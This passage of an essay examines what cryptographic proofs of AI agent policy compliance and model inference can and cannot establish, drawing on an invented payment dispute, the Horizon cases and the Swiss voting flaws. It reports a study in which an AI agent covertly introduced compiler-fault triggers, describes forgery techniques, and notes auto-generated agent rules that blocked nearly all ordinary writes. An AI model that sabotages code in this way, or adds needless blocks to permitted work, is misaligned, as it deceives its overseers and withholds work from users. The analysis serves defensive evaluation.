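A proof system's soundness error is the upper limit on the chance that a false statement passes. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, for a system that proves the output of language models. This figure includes the effect of a deliberate obstacle that forces a prover to compute about a billion hashes for each attempt at one stage of the proof. A forger computing a billion billion hashes a second would need roughly 300,000 years to pass a false statement.

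This number is an upper bound on how often a false statement about the equation would pass, and only if several assumptions hold. In a trial, someone could easily misuse it as the chance that the payment was improper, or even that the clerk is innocent.

One assumption is that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve. False proofs exist for these systems, but nobody knows how to find one in a reasonable time. Gopalakrishna's proofs depend on the discrete logarithm problem, which roughly means working out how many times someone added a point on a curve to itself, given only the starting point and the result. A large quantum computer could solve this. Solberg's system depends instead on hash functions, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers better. If someone later breaks a system, its old proofs could still be useful evidence, provided an outsider recorded them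 before the break.

The security of some systems also depends on how their keys were made. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández use Groth16, which produces short proofs but needs a one-off ceremony to create the keys. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from the ceremony could forge proofs that pass every check. Gopalakrishna's method needs no such ceremony.

The last assumption is that the software contains the equation its designers intended. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández argue that a forger must either defeat the proof system or exploit a mismatch between the intended rule and the coded one. The soundness error covers only the first possibility.

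Testing can't confirm a system's soundness error, the chance that it accepts a forged proof. Gopalakrishna made 2,000 random attempts to forge a proof in one version of his system, and all failed. Those failures alone show only that such attempts probably succeed less than once in about 700 tries. He rightly describes the test as a check on his software and relies on the mathematics for security.

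### Proving which model produced the output

A policy proof does not depend on which AI model proposed the payment, and it would be just as valid if a person had typed it in. To show that a particular model produced a particular output, the firm would need a proof of inference. Inference is the calculation a trained model performs to produce its answer.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains why people might want a cryptographic proof. Someone who uses an AI model over the internet can't tell whether the answers come from the model they asked for or from a cheaper one substituted by an intermediary. With Anthropic's system, FlashProve, the provider publishes a commitment to its model and then proves that each response came from that model.

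In the firm's case, a proof of inference could show that the model it had tested and approved wrote "pay £9,600 to supplier 42" after receiving a certain text. It would not show that the decision was good. If the text included a forged invoice, the proof would show that the model had processed the forgery correctly. The clerk might still find this proof more useful than the policy proof, because it ties the payment to the exact text that prompted it. If the firm let her see that text, it could suggest that an outsider was involved.

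These proofs used to be too slow for agents. In August 2026 Gopalakrishna left them out of his system, citing a proving time of about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. By November Solberg had proved the output of a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor. The proof covered 4,096 tokens, or word fragments, and cost 6.4 US cents. It took at least 41 times as long as running the model, and about 15,000 times as long as Gopalakrishna's proof that an amount is within a limit. An agent that makes hundreds of small decisions an hour could not wait that long for each one, but the delay and cost are small for a £9,600 payment.

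Ordinary language models use approximate arithmetic, and their results can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the machine is handling. Solberg's method therefore proves the output of a version that uses only whole numbers and exact rounding rules. This version's first choice for the next token matches the original model's 86.3% of the time. A provider would have to run this version for its customers, because the proof does not apply to the original. The proofs also leak information about the model, and about 19,000 of them would reveal its parameters, so the method suits models that are already public.

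FlashProve hides the parameters and works on a much larger model. According to Solberg, it proves the output of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token, and its proofs are about a seventh the size of his. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving takes 70 to 95 times the resources needed to run the model.

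However, the two systems do not prove the same thing. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token. An optional setting checks every token of a response but applies a looser test. Solberg adds that if someone cuts a response short, the shortened version can pass as the full response. If the model wrote "pay £9,600 once the supplier has confirmed its new bank details", a proof could be valid for "pay £9,600". His own system also proves that the model had finished its response. A court that heard only that a party had "proved the model's output" would not know about this difference.

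Faster methods provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, which took 388 seconds, with a method that locks in the whole calculation in under 6 milliseconds. The faster method then reveals the values along only one path through the model for checking, so it could miss an error elsewhere in the calculation. Its proof is also larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for the full proof.

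Another option is to keep the inputs and run the model again. Zhou calculates that if *n* such replays all match, a dishonest agent could still be departing from its declared model in up to 1 − *α*^(1/*n*) of its actions, at a significance level of *α*. With 100 matching replays and the usual 5% level, this is about 3%. That may satisfy an auditor who is checking thousands of payments, but it provides little evidence about one disputed payment unless someone replays that payment too. Zhou also found an almost sixfold difference in how consistently nine models from seven providers repeated their outputs.

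### Measured and simulated results

Some published speeds for these systems come from simulations. In *The Aegis Protocol*, Adapala and Alugubelly (2025) proposed that agents prove their compliance with a policy, and reported a median proving time of 2.79 seconds. This figure came from a simulation that generated no proofs. After trouble with the cryptographic software, they drew each proving time at random from a distribution whose median they had set to about 2.79 seconds to match published benchmarks. They also reported that none of 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, but the simulated attackers never changed tactics. Neither result is evidence of how a working system would perform.

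| System | What the proof covers | Time to make | Time to check | Size | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishna | An amount is within a limit | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes | Measured |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | An agent's plan satisfies a policy | 352 ms | 309 ms | 805 bytes | Measured, including the time to start the program |
| Adapala and Alugubelly | An action satisfies a policy | 2.79 s | Not given | Not given | Simulated |
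| Solberg | A model with 32 billion parameters produced a text | 92.5 s | 19 s | 141 MB | Measured |

The measurements come from different machines and cover different tasks, so the table shows only rough orders of magnitude. The hardware and the method can matter more than the size of the model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that another system, DeepProve, needed about 104 seconds for 16 tokens with GPT-2 Small, a far smaller model, using 32 threads of an ordinary processor.

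*NanoZK* (2026) labels its figure of about two minutes for GPT-2 as a projection. The figure is based on measurements of smaller components on ordinary processors, converted into times for a graphics processor with a single multiplier.

Signatures and logs still take much less computation than most proofs. Zhou measured 97 microseconds to verify an agent's credentials with ordinary signatures and hashes, and 13.8 milliseconds for a version with zero-knowledge features. Both times are negligible compared with a language model's response time, so speed is no longer a good reason for a firm to omit a proof of a simple rule.

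The measured policy proofs cover only simple rules. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's prototype has one fixed policy built in, and its certificate doesn't identify the policy's version, whereas Gabbay's would. More fundamentally, Gopalakrishna notes that limits, lists and combinations of them translate well into equations, but questions of judgement do not. Software can prove the answer to "Is the amount at most £10,000?" but not to "Does this invoice look suspicious?", which has no exact answer. If the firm had asked a language model the second question, a proof of inference could show what the model answered, but not that the answer was correct.

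## How can a valid proof accompany a wrong action?

Even if nobody can forge a proof, the compiler translates every specification faithfully, and none of the software has bugs, the £9,600 payment to supplier 42 can still be wrong. This is because the proof connects the payment only to some equations and data. People chose the equations and typed in the data, and they can make mistakes or lie.

### The missing bank account

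The firm's specification doesn't mention bank accounts, so a payment to a fraudster satisfies it. The managers probably didn't think to include them, because anyone told to pay "an approved supplier" would assume the money should go to that supplier.

A fourth condition, that the money must go to the account in the supplier's record, would improve the specification but would not catch a false record. In Gabbay's arithmetic, this condition adds the term (account paid − account on record)². Suppose the real supplier's account number ends in 5210 and the fraudster's in 7731. If someone has already put the fraudster's account into the record, the new term is (7731 − 7731)² = 0 and the payment still passes.

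The firm could instead compare the payment with the account that a colleague checked when the firm first approved the supplier. That gives (7731 − 5210)² = 6,355,441, and the agent could not make a valid proof. But this version would also block payments to a supplier that had really changed banks. The firm would need an exception, perhaps for changes confirmed by telephone. Since the agent can't listen to the call, it would have to rely on a box in the record marked "confirmed", and whoever planted the false account could tick that box too.

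### The source-integrity gap

A proof alone can't show that its data matches the organisation's own records. Gopalakrishna named this problem the source-integrity gap in August 2026, and he considers it a more serious limit on such systems than the time needed to make a proof. Of the five other systems he compared with his own, four did not address the gap, and the fifth, by Rhodes and Kang, relies on a trusted recorder.

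He describes two ways to narrow it. He prefers to put the proof software next to the source records, so that the agent never handles the value, and to have the source sign the commitment. Alternatively, the source can give the agent the value with a signature that ties it to the commitment. Either way, an agent controlled by an attacker cannot invent a purchase order for £9,600, because it cannot produce the source's signature. If the proof software runs on a secure chip, Gopalakrishna would also build a way to recognise the real source into the attested program. The untrusted host computer could then delay or block the data, but could not pass off a false database as the real one.

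None of this would have stopped the payment to the fraudster. The firm's database would have signed the altered record with a genuine signature. Signed data comes from a known system and has not changed since that system signed it, but it may have been false when somebody typed it in.

It therefore matters who signs. The firm's own database is poor evidence of who owns a bank account, because anyone with the clerk's password can edit it. A signed statement from the receiving bank, naming the account holder, would be much better, since neither the clerk nor someone with her password could alter the bank's records. If the specification had required that name to match the supplier's, the payment would probably have failed. But the firm would then depend on the bank's identity checks, and a fraudster who opened an account in the supplier's name would still get the money.

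Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, objects more generally that checking a process while accepting its inputs means assuming that whoever controls the inputs is honest. In the clerk's case, the firm offering the proof also runs the database.

### Old rules and later events

In Gopalakrishna's tests, a proof made for one version of a policy failed under another. A payment system that accepts only the latest version will therefore reject old proofs. But the latest specification may lag behind the latest policy. If managers lower the limit to £5,000 on Monday and a programmer updates the specification on Thursday, a £9,600 payment on Tuesday breaks the policy and still gets a valid proof.

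A rule that comes from legislation is harder to keep up to date. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) calculated the tax on 2,000 invented American tax returns. Using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of them.

Even a program written from the right year's law can be wrong if it omits a transitional provision. South Korea replaced its test for small and medium-sized firms in 2015, but a provision at the end of the amending decree let firms that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. When Bae wrote a program from the main rules without this provision, its results matched firms' own reports in 83% to 86% of cases for 2015 to 2017. Adding the provision raised this to between 89% and 90%.

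A later event, such as an edit to the bank details, can also change where a certified payment goes if the payment system looks up supplier 42's account only after the agent has made the proof. The firm could prevent this by putting the account number in the certified payment order and having the bank accept nothing else.

Several payments can also be improper together even if each is proper on its own. Four payments of £9,600 in a day, each with its own purchase order, would each satisfy the £10,000 limit but total £38,400. If the managers meant to limit how much the agent could lose in a day, the specification has to include a running total, which is another input that someone must keep accurate.

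### Putting "reasonable" into a formula

Suppose the firm's policy also required "reasonable care" over changes to bank details. A programmer might translate this as "an employee has telephoned the number on file". That rule would usually be sensible. But it would be useless if the fraudster had also changed the telephone number, and needlessly strict if the supplier's director had confirmed the change in person. A court deciding what was reasonable would consider these circumstances and others that nobody had foreseen.

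Bae found a real standard of this kind in German hospital law. Hospitals normally need a minimum number of certain operations to be entitled to perform them, but insurers' decisions also depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about a hospital. Among hospitals below the minimum, the share that insurers still accepted rose from 34% to 64% within the four years Bae studied, and no fixed threshold can reproduce decisions like these.

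Purely numerical rules can be just as troublesome. *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues, 2018) examines the EU's limits on driving time for lorry and bus drivers, which computers enforce from recordings made in the cab. A driver must take a weekly rest, and a rest that spans two weeks may count towards either, but not both. The regulation doesn't specify how to choose. One sensible-looking algorithm counts a 72-hour rest towards the earlier week, which leaves no rest for the later one, so the driver is fined for the week in which he rested most.

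Jespersen and colleagues conclude that programmers, rather than legislators, decide what such a law requires. A firm that makes legal software for road transport funded their project, but anyone can check the example against the regulation. A proof that the program followed its specification would be valid for that fine, and so would a proof for a different algorithm that gave the opposite result.

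### How often do translations go wrong?

Several recent experiments have measured how well people and language models turn legal text into formal rules. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) had models translate contract clauses into logic, then used a solver, a program that works out exactly what follows from a set of formulas. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compared different models' versions of the same EU provisions. Bae checked a hand-written program and programs written by language models against companies' annual reports. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a smaller exercise that gave a few short rules to a single model. Each experiment compared its translations with something different, so the rates cannot be ranked.

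| Study | Who translated what | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Five language models; clauses from confidentiality agreements | Answers by trained people | 42% to 75% correct |
| Vernie and Grabmair | Nine language models; ten EU provisions | One another | About half of 304 comparable pairs would decide some case differently |
| Bae | Bae; Korean rules on small firms | 10,901 yearly statements by firms about their own status | 89.1% agreement |
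| Bae | Gemini 3.8 Flash, given the right provisions; the same rules | Bae's program, then the firms' statements | 98.9%, then 89.0% agreement |
| *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language* | A model from January 2024; four rules | Test cases | Three of the four wrong, though the code ran |

Wang and colleagues' results are the closest to the situation of a court with a perfect proof. A solver makes no logical mistakes, so its wrong answers came from the formulas the models gave it. Two of the five models scored below 48%, the score for always choosing the most common answer.

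Most errors were cautious, meaning the solver failed to reach a conclusion that people had accepted. In a payment system, such an error would hold up a proper payment. The more dangerous error, finding support that isn't there, occurred in 1% to 13% of the examples, depending on the model.

Some of the difficulty comes from the text itself. One agreement covered information regardless of the "form in which it is disclosed". Most lawyers would say that this includes things said aloud, but in strict logic that follows only if someone adds that speech is a form of disclosure. When Wang and colleagues relabelled several hundred examples by strict logic, they changed 89 definite answers to undecided and only 18 the other way. Two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed with each other on 81% of the labels. Bae also cites a 2021 study by Witt and colleagues, in which legally trained people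 coding the Australian Copyright Act produced different versions unless they first agreed on the key terms.

Vernie and Grabmair found that models split four to four on whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits a system, sold to the police, that sorts people by race from their faces. The models had read an exception for law enforcement differently when they wrote rules for the article, and the European Commission and a civil-society group also disagree about that exception. The seller could obtain a valid proof of compliance by choosing one of the four specifications that did not prohibit the system.

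The models in that experiment had only the text of each provision, without guidelines or case law, so a lawyer with access to those sources would probably have done better. Comparing versions also can't reveal an error they share. Two of the models made the same mistake in a provision on unfair contract terms, and comparing only those two would not have exposed it.

Bae's two results for Gemini show how easily a test can make a translation look more accurate than it is. The model's programs nearly always matched Bae's own reading of the law, but they matched the firms' statements no better than Bae's program did. The 11% disagreement may partly reflect firms' mistakes about their own status. But in a sample of 60 disagreements, Bae traced about a third to tests of independence that the program leaves out, the same kind of omission as the missing bank account. Under these tests, a firm that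 belongs to a large group may not count as small. Agreement also fell to 77% for firms within 20% of the size limit, which are the firms most likely to end up in a dispute.

The errors in the Wolfram exercise were hard to see because the code ran and looked plausible. One check came out true whatever the facts were, so a proof based on it would always be valid. For another rule, about a satellite and the International Space Station, the code used a distance function that ignores height, so a point 400 kilometres up counts as zero metres from the ground beneath it. The paper predicts that newer models will translate better.

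Other results are more encouraging. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), GPT-4o turned data-breach laws from 13 American states into code that nearly always ran and mostly preserved the structure and details of the text, though this is an easier test than deciding cases correctly. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) reports that a model recovered much of the structure of Article 6 of the EU's data protection law, but sometimes simplified or added things in ways that changed the scope of key terms. It concludes that experts have to check the result.

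The experiment most like the firm's situation concerned an AI agent that handles hospital records. Other researchers had written a policy of 88 rules for it and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used language models to translate more of the policy into code automatically. Even with the hand-coded rules already in place, the new rules blocked 85 of 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to write to a record.

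Mondl and colleagues, who work for a company that develops such controls, present this as wider coverage of the policy. But two of the most frequently triggered rules required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before writing anything. The paper measures how much the rules cover but gives no error rate, because it does not report how many of the blocked entries a doctor would have approved.

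None of these experiments tested anything as simple as "the amount is at most £10,000", which a current model or a competent programmer would almost certainly translate correctly. The risk in the firm's case comes from the phrase "approved supplier", which looks just as simple.

### Would proofs have saved the sub-postmasters?

Hicks concluded that proofs of correct execution would not have entirely prevented the injustice of the Horizon cases. A program can run exactly as written and still have flawed logic. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) similarly argues that when software applies legislation, exact execution removes one kind of error, but the guarantee is only as good as the rules.

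Horizon's known bugs show how a valid proof can accompany a wrong action. In 2003, its code doubled an entry instead of reversing it. The code ran exactly as written, so a proof of execution would have been valid for the false total of £27,820. At Dalmellington, such a proof would have covered all four receipts of £8,000.

Hicks also mentions practical difficulties. Proving all of a large program correct may cost too much. If the Post Office had proved only the accounting part, a faulty display could still have shown a wrong figure, and a sub-postmaster who corrected it by hand would have created a real discrepancy in accounts that had been correct. A proof might also fail because of a bug that didn't affect the money. For reasons like these, he prefers open logs.

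Proofs could have helped against tampering. Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions that looked like the sub-postmaster's. Horizon could have required every entry to carry a proof that the branch's program had produced it from input signed with the branch's key. Fujitsu then could not have inserted an entry unnoticed unless it had a copy of the key. Most of that protection comes from the signature, which takes far less computation than the proof.

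A proof that the accounts met a specification could have caught errors that a proof of execution would miss. In 2003 an entry and its reversal added up to £27,820, so no valid proof could have existed if the specification had required them to add up to zero. The records at Dalmellington, which showed £8,000 sent and £32,000 received, would have broken a rule that a branch must receive the same amount of cash as the other branch sent. These are elementary bookkeeping rules, and someone might well have thought to include them.

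But anyone who had thought of these checks could have built them into Horizon without cryptography. The proof would have let outsiders confirm that the checks had run, which is valuable when the operator is as unwilling to share information as the Post Office was. It still could not have shown whether cash was missing from a branch, because that depended on what had actually come in and gone out over the counter, and the specification could only compare records of it.

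At a trial, a proof of execution might have made matters worse. Gareth Jenkins told courts that he believed Horizon would accurately record the data it received. The prosecution could have supported him with a mathematical proof that the program had run correctly, and a jury might not have realised that the total could still be false.

Jespersen and colleagues suggest two stronger remedies for laws that computers enforce. One is formally verified software, which comes with a proof that the code meets its specification for every possible input. Verification could have exposed the 2003 bug, but only if the specification described reversals correctly. Their more radical suggestion is to make the algorithm itself the law, so that no meaning can be lost in translating law into code.

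That would close the gap between the specification and the law by definition, but the people affected might be no better off. If the Post Office's contracts had defined a sub-postmaster's debt as whatever Horizon calculated, sub-postmasters would have legally owed every false shortfall it reported.

### When does a formal rule help an auditor?

A defender of certificates can reply that a formal specification at least makes the rule explicit. A reader could easily miss that "approved supplier" involves no check of the bank account, but anyone can find that omission in the specification. Mondl and colleagues chose the policy language Cedar partly because people can read it, which lets security engineers audit the rules that a model has written. Jespersen and colleagues found several of the flaws in the driving regulation by trying to state it precisely.

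This is a good reply if the auditor can see a readable version of the specification. But the certificate may contain only an identifier for the policy, and a firm could treat the policy as a trade secret. The compiled equations would be little use to the clerk's lawyer, who would need the human-written version, the policy in ordinary language, and an explanation of what each input means. If one condition is a language model's answer to "Does this invoice look suspicious?", the real rule is inside the model, and reading the specification will not reveal it.

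The auditor also needs a written policy to compare the specification with. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sets two tests: every relevant requirement in the written policy must appear in the formal rules, and every formal rule must have a basis in the policy. For the second test, a language model translates each rule back into ordinary language without seeing the original, and the system compares the translation with the original. These tests would detect that a programmer had left out the £10,000 limit, but not that the bank account requirement was missing, because the managers never wrote it down.

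Concrete cases are better at revealing what nobody wrote down. Vernie and Grabmair's method uses a solver to find facts on which two versions of a rule give different results, then describes them as a short story for a lawyer to judge. The clerk's expert could do something similar by asking whether the specification would accept a payment to supplier 42 an hour after someone changed its bank account. It would, and a jury could understand why that matters without following the equations.

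Such a review is easier for three conditions than for 88, and more useful before the agent starts making payments than after the money has gone. It also requires someone with the authority to change the rule. Hicks objects that an automatic yes-or-no check takes its rule as given and leaves little room to dispute it. Gabbay leaves writing and auditing specifications to governance and independent review, neither of which his proposal provides.

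A full audit of the specification would let the clerk show that anyone able to edit the supplier record could redirect a payment while leaving the agent with a valid proof. But to find out who edited the record, she would need the database's change history.

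## How can a false proof pass the check?

A soundness error of one in 10³¹ describes only the mathematics of a proof system. If people make a mistake when turning that mathematics into software, keys and chips, a false statement may pass every time. In the invented dispute, such a mistake would mean that the agent may have broken its specification after all, because someone controlling it could have paid an unlisted supplier and still produced a certificate that passed.

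### Counting the known faults

Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 faults that people had reported between 2018 and 2024 in software for short cryptographic proofs.

| Layer | Faults | Faults that could let a false statement pass |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints (the equations that the data must satisfy) | 99 | 94 |
| Proof system, including the verifier program | 23 | 17 |
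| Application around the proof | 13 | 11 |
| Compiler | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 141 | 124 |

These counts partly reflect where people looked. Security audits supplied 101 of the 141 faults, but all six compiler faults came from public bug trackers. The survey left out the ceremonies that create keys and has no category for hardware.

In 2024 Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed theft through such a fault. By the autumn of 2026 thieves had used forged proofs against at least three cryptocurrency services. Most of the evidence comes from cryptocurrencies, where the code is often public and a forged proof can be worth millions. It shows which parts fail, but those conditions make it a poor guide to how often a payment agent's proofs would be false.

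### A missing equation

The firm's limit check shows how constraints can fail. It stops a payment of £10,400, which would leave −400, only because a separate equation forces each binary digit of the unused amount to be 0 or 1. If the programmer forgets the equation for the digit that counts sixteens, a dishonest prover can enter −25 there. Because 16 × −25 = −400, the payment then gets a valid proof.

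Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the missing equation. The firm's own software would still enter proper digits, so payments under the limit would pass and payments over it would fail. The fault has no effect until somebody writes software to exploit it, so an honest agent is very unlikely to produce a false proof this way by accident. A party who blames a missing equation therefore also has to suggest who exploited it.

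*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a real fault of this kind in OpenVM, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). A zkVM is software that can prove the execution of ordinary programs without anyone having to write equations for each one. OpenVM splits certain 12-digit binary numbers into two parts. The design relied on there being only one way to split each number, but no equation limited the size of the upper part. A dishonest prover could therefore use 8,191 in place of 4,095 and prove a calculation that never happened.

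Wen and colleagues gathered 37 known faults from six widely used zkVMs, and 28 of them were missing constraints. They built a tool that tampers with the private input at the steps where mistakes are likely, then tests whether the equations still hold. It found 25 of the 37, while the tool from *Arguzz* (2025) found five. It also found 14 previously unreported faults, all of which the developers have since fixed. Even the better tool missed 12 known faults, so a clean result from it gives limited reassurance.

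### The compiler

A zkVM proves that a compiled program ran correctly. If the compiler made a mistake, that program may not do what its source code describes. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) tested 88 known compiler faults that affect Rust, the language most zkVM programs are written in. On SP1, a popular zkVM, 48 of them produced a wrong output, which SP1 would have proved just as it would a correct one.

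These faults seldom affect programs by accident. When Tan and colleagues built 13 existing programs with faulty and corrected compilers, 447 of 552 pairs were identical, and the rest either had the same code or gave the same results on every input they tried. Deliberate misuse was easier. They asked an AI agent to write changes that looked like routine improvements but triggered a known compiler fault, and it succeeded in 11 of 20 projects for about $40 each. Most of these changes only made the program fail on a valid input, but four made it produce a wrong output. In one case, a photo editor would have left a picture unchanged and proved that it was the darkened version. Reviewing the source code could not have revealed the problem, because it was correct.

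In Gabbay's scheme, a different compiler turns the policy directly into equations. This would avoid Rust's faults, but the compiler could have faults of its own. He lists how to test or verify it as an open question.

The program itself can also be wrong. In 2026 Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had designed a very efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common kind of encryption. Two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof of an even better result, although it had made no scientific advance. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the firm had exploited mistakes in Google's Rust code. Google has corrected the code, and its scientific claims are unaffected.

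### The proof system, its keys and the verifier

Sometimes the proof system is unsound. Wen and colleagues describe a flaw in the original proof system of Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides the details of payments. The flaw could have let someone create unlimited amounts of the currency, which was then worth about $1 billion, until an upgrade removed it. In September 2026 the payment service Payy lost around $1.9 million through a forged withdrawal. According to Tan and colleagues, Payy had written its own equations correctly, but the proof software it relied on had a bug.

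A more general worry concerns the Fiat–Shamir method, in which software picks the random test point by hashing what the prover has locked in. Its usual security argument assumes that a hash is as unpredictable as a random choice. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this assumption can fail for a popular family of proof systems based on a protocol called GKR. Whatever hash function the designers choose, someone can construct a program for which a false result passes the check. Earlier examples involved proof systems that researchers had designed to fail.

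The result requires a specially constructed program, so it is more dangerous when the prover can choose or influence the program. A fixed policy with three simple conditions, written by someone other than the prover, would be a poor target.

Even a sound proof system fails if its keys are wrong. The security firm zkSecurity explains that the keys for Groth16, the system with very short proofs, contain several values that must come from secret random numbers. The cryptocurrency service FoomCash went into operation with two of these values identical, so its verifier accepted forged withdrawal proofs. FoomCash lost $2.26 million, according to the trade newsletter *Blockchain Security Brief* (Rekt News, 2026). Another service, Veil Cash, lost money through the same mistake. Everyone who relied on the services had assumed that someone had completed the setup.

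The verifier program can also be at fault. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026) describes a verifier that used four numbers supplied by the prover without comparing them with the trusted values in its key. A dishonest prover could have made the verifier accept any false statement and created coins on the Dusk network, which had a market value of about $60 million.

### Secure chips

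Hardware attestation depends on a signing key that should never leave the chip. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company recovered such keys from servers with recent Intel processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The chips encrypt the data they send to memory, which their designers had assumed would be enough protection. Someone with a recovered key can sign a false statement that a program ran on a secure chip.

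The researchers needed physical access to the server, and the chip makers do not promise protection against attacks that require it. This limit is reasonable if the danger comes from strangers on the internet, but less reassuring if the firm offering the attestation in court owns the server.

### The Swiss voting system

In February 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of a new internet voting system, as the authorities required. The code was already certified, and the supplier, Scytl, had stated that outside cryptographic experts had examined the protocols. Swiss Post wanted permission to offer the system to every voter in the cantons that chose it, which required that auditors be able to confirm the result mathematically even if all but one of the system's servers were compromised.

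Before anyone decrypts the votes, several servers shuffle them in turn so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. Each server also changes the encryption, which makes every vote look different, so an observer can't see whether a server has replaced some of the votes. Each server therefore has to prove that the votes it passed on were the ones it received.

This proof relied on a longer version of the commitments in Gopalakrishna's system, *C* = *vG* + *rH*, which lock in a hidden value *v* using a random number *r*. The commitment is binding only if nobody knows how *G* and *H* are related. Suppose someone knows that *G* is 3 times *H*. A commitment to 5 with *r* = 1 is then 5 × 3 + 1 = 16 times *H*, and a commitment to 4 with *r* = 4 is also 4 × 3 + 4 = 16 times *H*. That person could lock in 5 and later make it appear to have been 4.

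In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) found that the Swiss software gave each server a chance to learn this kind of secret. Each server calculated its own public values from secret random numbers. If it deleted the secrets, the commitments were binding, but no auditor could check that it had done so. A server that kept them could alter votes and still produce a valid proof. Lewis and colleagues made example proofs for altered votes, and these passed the system's check. One of their two methods also required information from voters' devices, and the other worked only for certain ways of encoding the candidates.

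The inventors of the shuffle proof had stated clearly that its security depended on nobody knowing these secrets. Scytl also had a formal proof that the whole system was secure, and Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think its logic was wrong. But this proof assumed the shuffle was sound and did not cover how the software made the public values.

In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues report that Scytl said its software already contained code for making the values safely. The system was not using that code, and as far as the researchers know, no official audit had noticed. Two other researchers independently found the same flaw once outsiders could read the source code.

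The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) announced that the system did not produce conclusive proofs or meet the legal requirements, and the Chancellery promised to review its certification procedure. Swiss Post replied in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that an attacker would have needed control of its secure computers and help from several insiders, and that the new system had never handled a real vote. That is true, but the proofs were meant to protect the election against insiders. Swiss Post also said that the error had come to light in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl (2019) disputed this account.

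Researchers soon found more faults. In some of the proofs, the software left part of the statement out of the Fiat–Shamir hash, so a dishonest prover could choose the statement after learning the test. One fault also affected an older system that four cantons had used since 2016, and Swiss Post (2019) withdrew that system from the votes of 19 May. Haines and colleagues add that other Scytl software had some of the same faults when New South Wales used it in a state election.

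Lewis and colleagues found nothing to suggest that anyone had planted the shuffle flaw, but they pointed out that a sensible saboteur would choose a flaw that looked like an accident. If the firm in the invented dispute both made the proofs and generated the values they depend on, it would be in a similar position to one of the Swiss servers. Gabbay accepts that a certificate cannot show that anyone governed these values properly, so the firm would need separate evidence of how it generated them.

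### How proofs lose value with age

Someone may discover a weakness in a proof system years after a court has relied on one of its proofs. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the statement gives no reason to doubt any particular proof system. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the United States' post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

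A newer design is not necessarily safer. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although it affected no system in use.

The joint statement also says that the weaknesses "have always existed", which matters for old evidence. Suppose that in 2030 someone publishes a way to forge the firm's type of proof. If an outsider recorded the firm's proof in 2026, the firm can argue that nobody knew how to forge it then. But someone might already have found the method and kept it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Secret forgery is far-fetched for a £9,600 payment, because anyone with such a method would have more profitable uses for it.

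Some commitments become unreliable sooner than proofs do. With Gopalakrishna's type, anyone who can work out how *G* and *H* are related can open an old commitment to a new value, so recording the commitment in 2026 would not be enough. If the firm waited until after the break to reveal the purchase order behind it, the clerk could reasonably object that the firm had chosen the amount afterwards. The firm could avoid this by giving an outsider a sealed copy of the data at the time of payment.

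Newly discovered software faults also weaken old proofs, and they are much more common than mathematical breakthroughs. Correcting a missing constraint protects future payments, but proofs from the faulty version still pass the old check. An expert needs to know which version made a proof, and the identifiers in Gabbay's certificate would help. If the firm has kept the private input, it can also use the corrected software to make a new proof of the old payment.

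### What can engineers do about it?

The main remedies are machine-checked software, a second proof system, audits and regular replacement of keys. Each covers only part of the chain.

| Layer | Machine-checked software | A second, independent proof system | Audit | Replacing keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Covers it if someone verifies the compiler | Helps if it uses a different compiler | Has seldom found these faults | No help |
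| Constraints | Covers them if someone verifies the equations | Helps unless both teams make the same mistake | Has found most of the known faults | No help |
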